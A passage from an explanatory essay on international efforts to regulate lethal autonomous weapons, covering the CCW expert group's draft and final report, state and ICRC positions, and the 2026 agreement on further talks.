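The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by their group of experts, says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It also says that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and must be able to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

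Most of this would not have saved the family. The commander had limited the target type, the hours and the area, though not the number of attacks. The draft would also require weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that can disable themselves, so an aircraft that nobody could recall might still comply by shutting down at 04:00. Its requirement that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects might have ruled out the mission if read more strictly, but reasonable lawyers could disagree.

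The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 that includes measures on responsibility and accountability. At a meeting to prepare the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained during the final negotiations that a weapon counts as autonomous if it chooses targets from a class set by people, such as "tracked vehicles in this area", but not if the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation as the target. Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, the references to human control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

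Others wanted much more. In a working paper for the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Those weapons could attack a tank but not a bridge, which becomes a military target only because of its location or use. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the experts in March, argued that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This goes too far as a claim about blame, because a commander who knowingly sends an uncontrollable weapon into a town deserves blame for giving up control. It is more persuasive as a warning that investigators will find it harder to show what anyone knew when control is weak.

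On 21 November 2026 the member states agreed to hold further talks to develop new rules within two years, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. All 128 members have to agree, so any one can block a treaty. Reuters reports that some observers want states to consider negotiating elsewhere. That could produce binding rules sooner, but probably without several of the countries that make the weapons.
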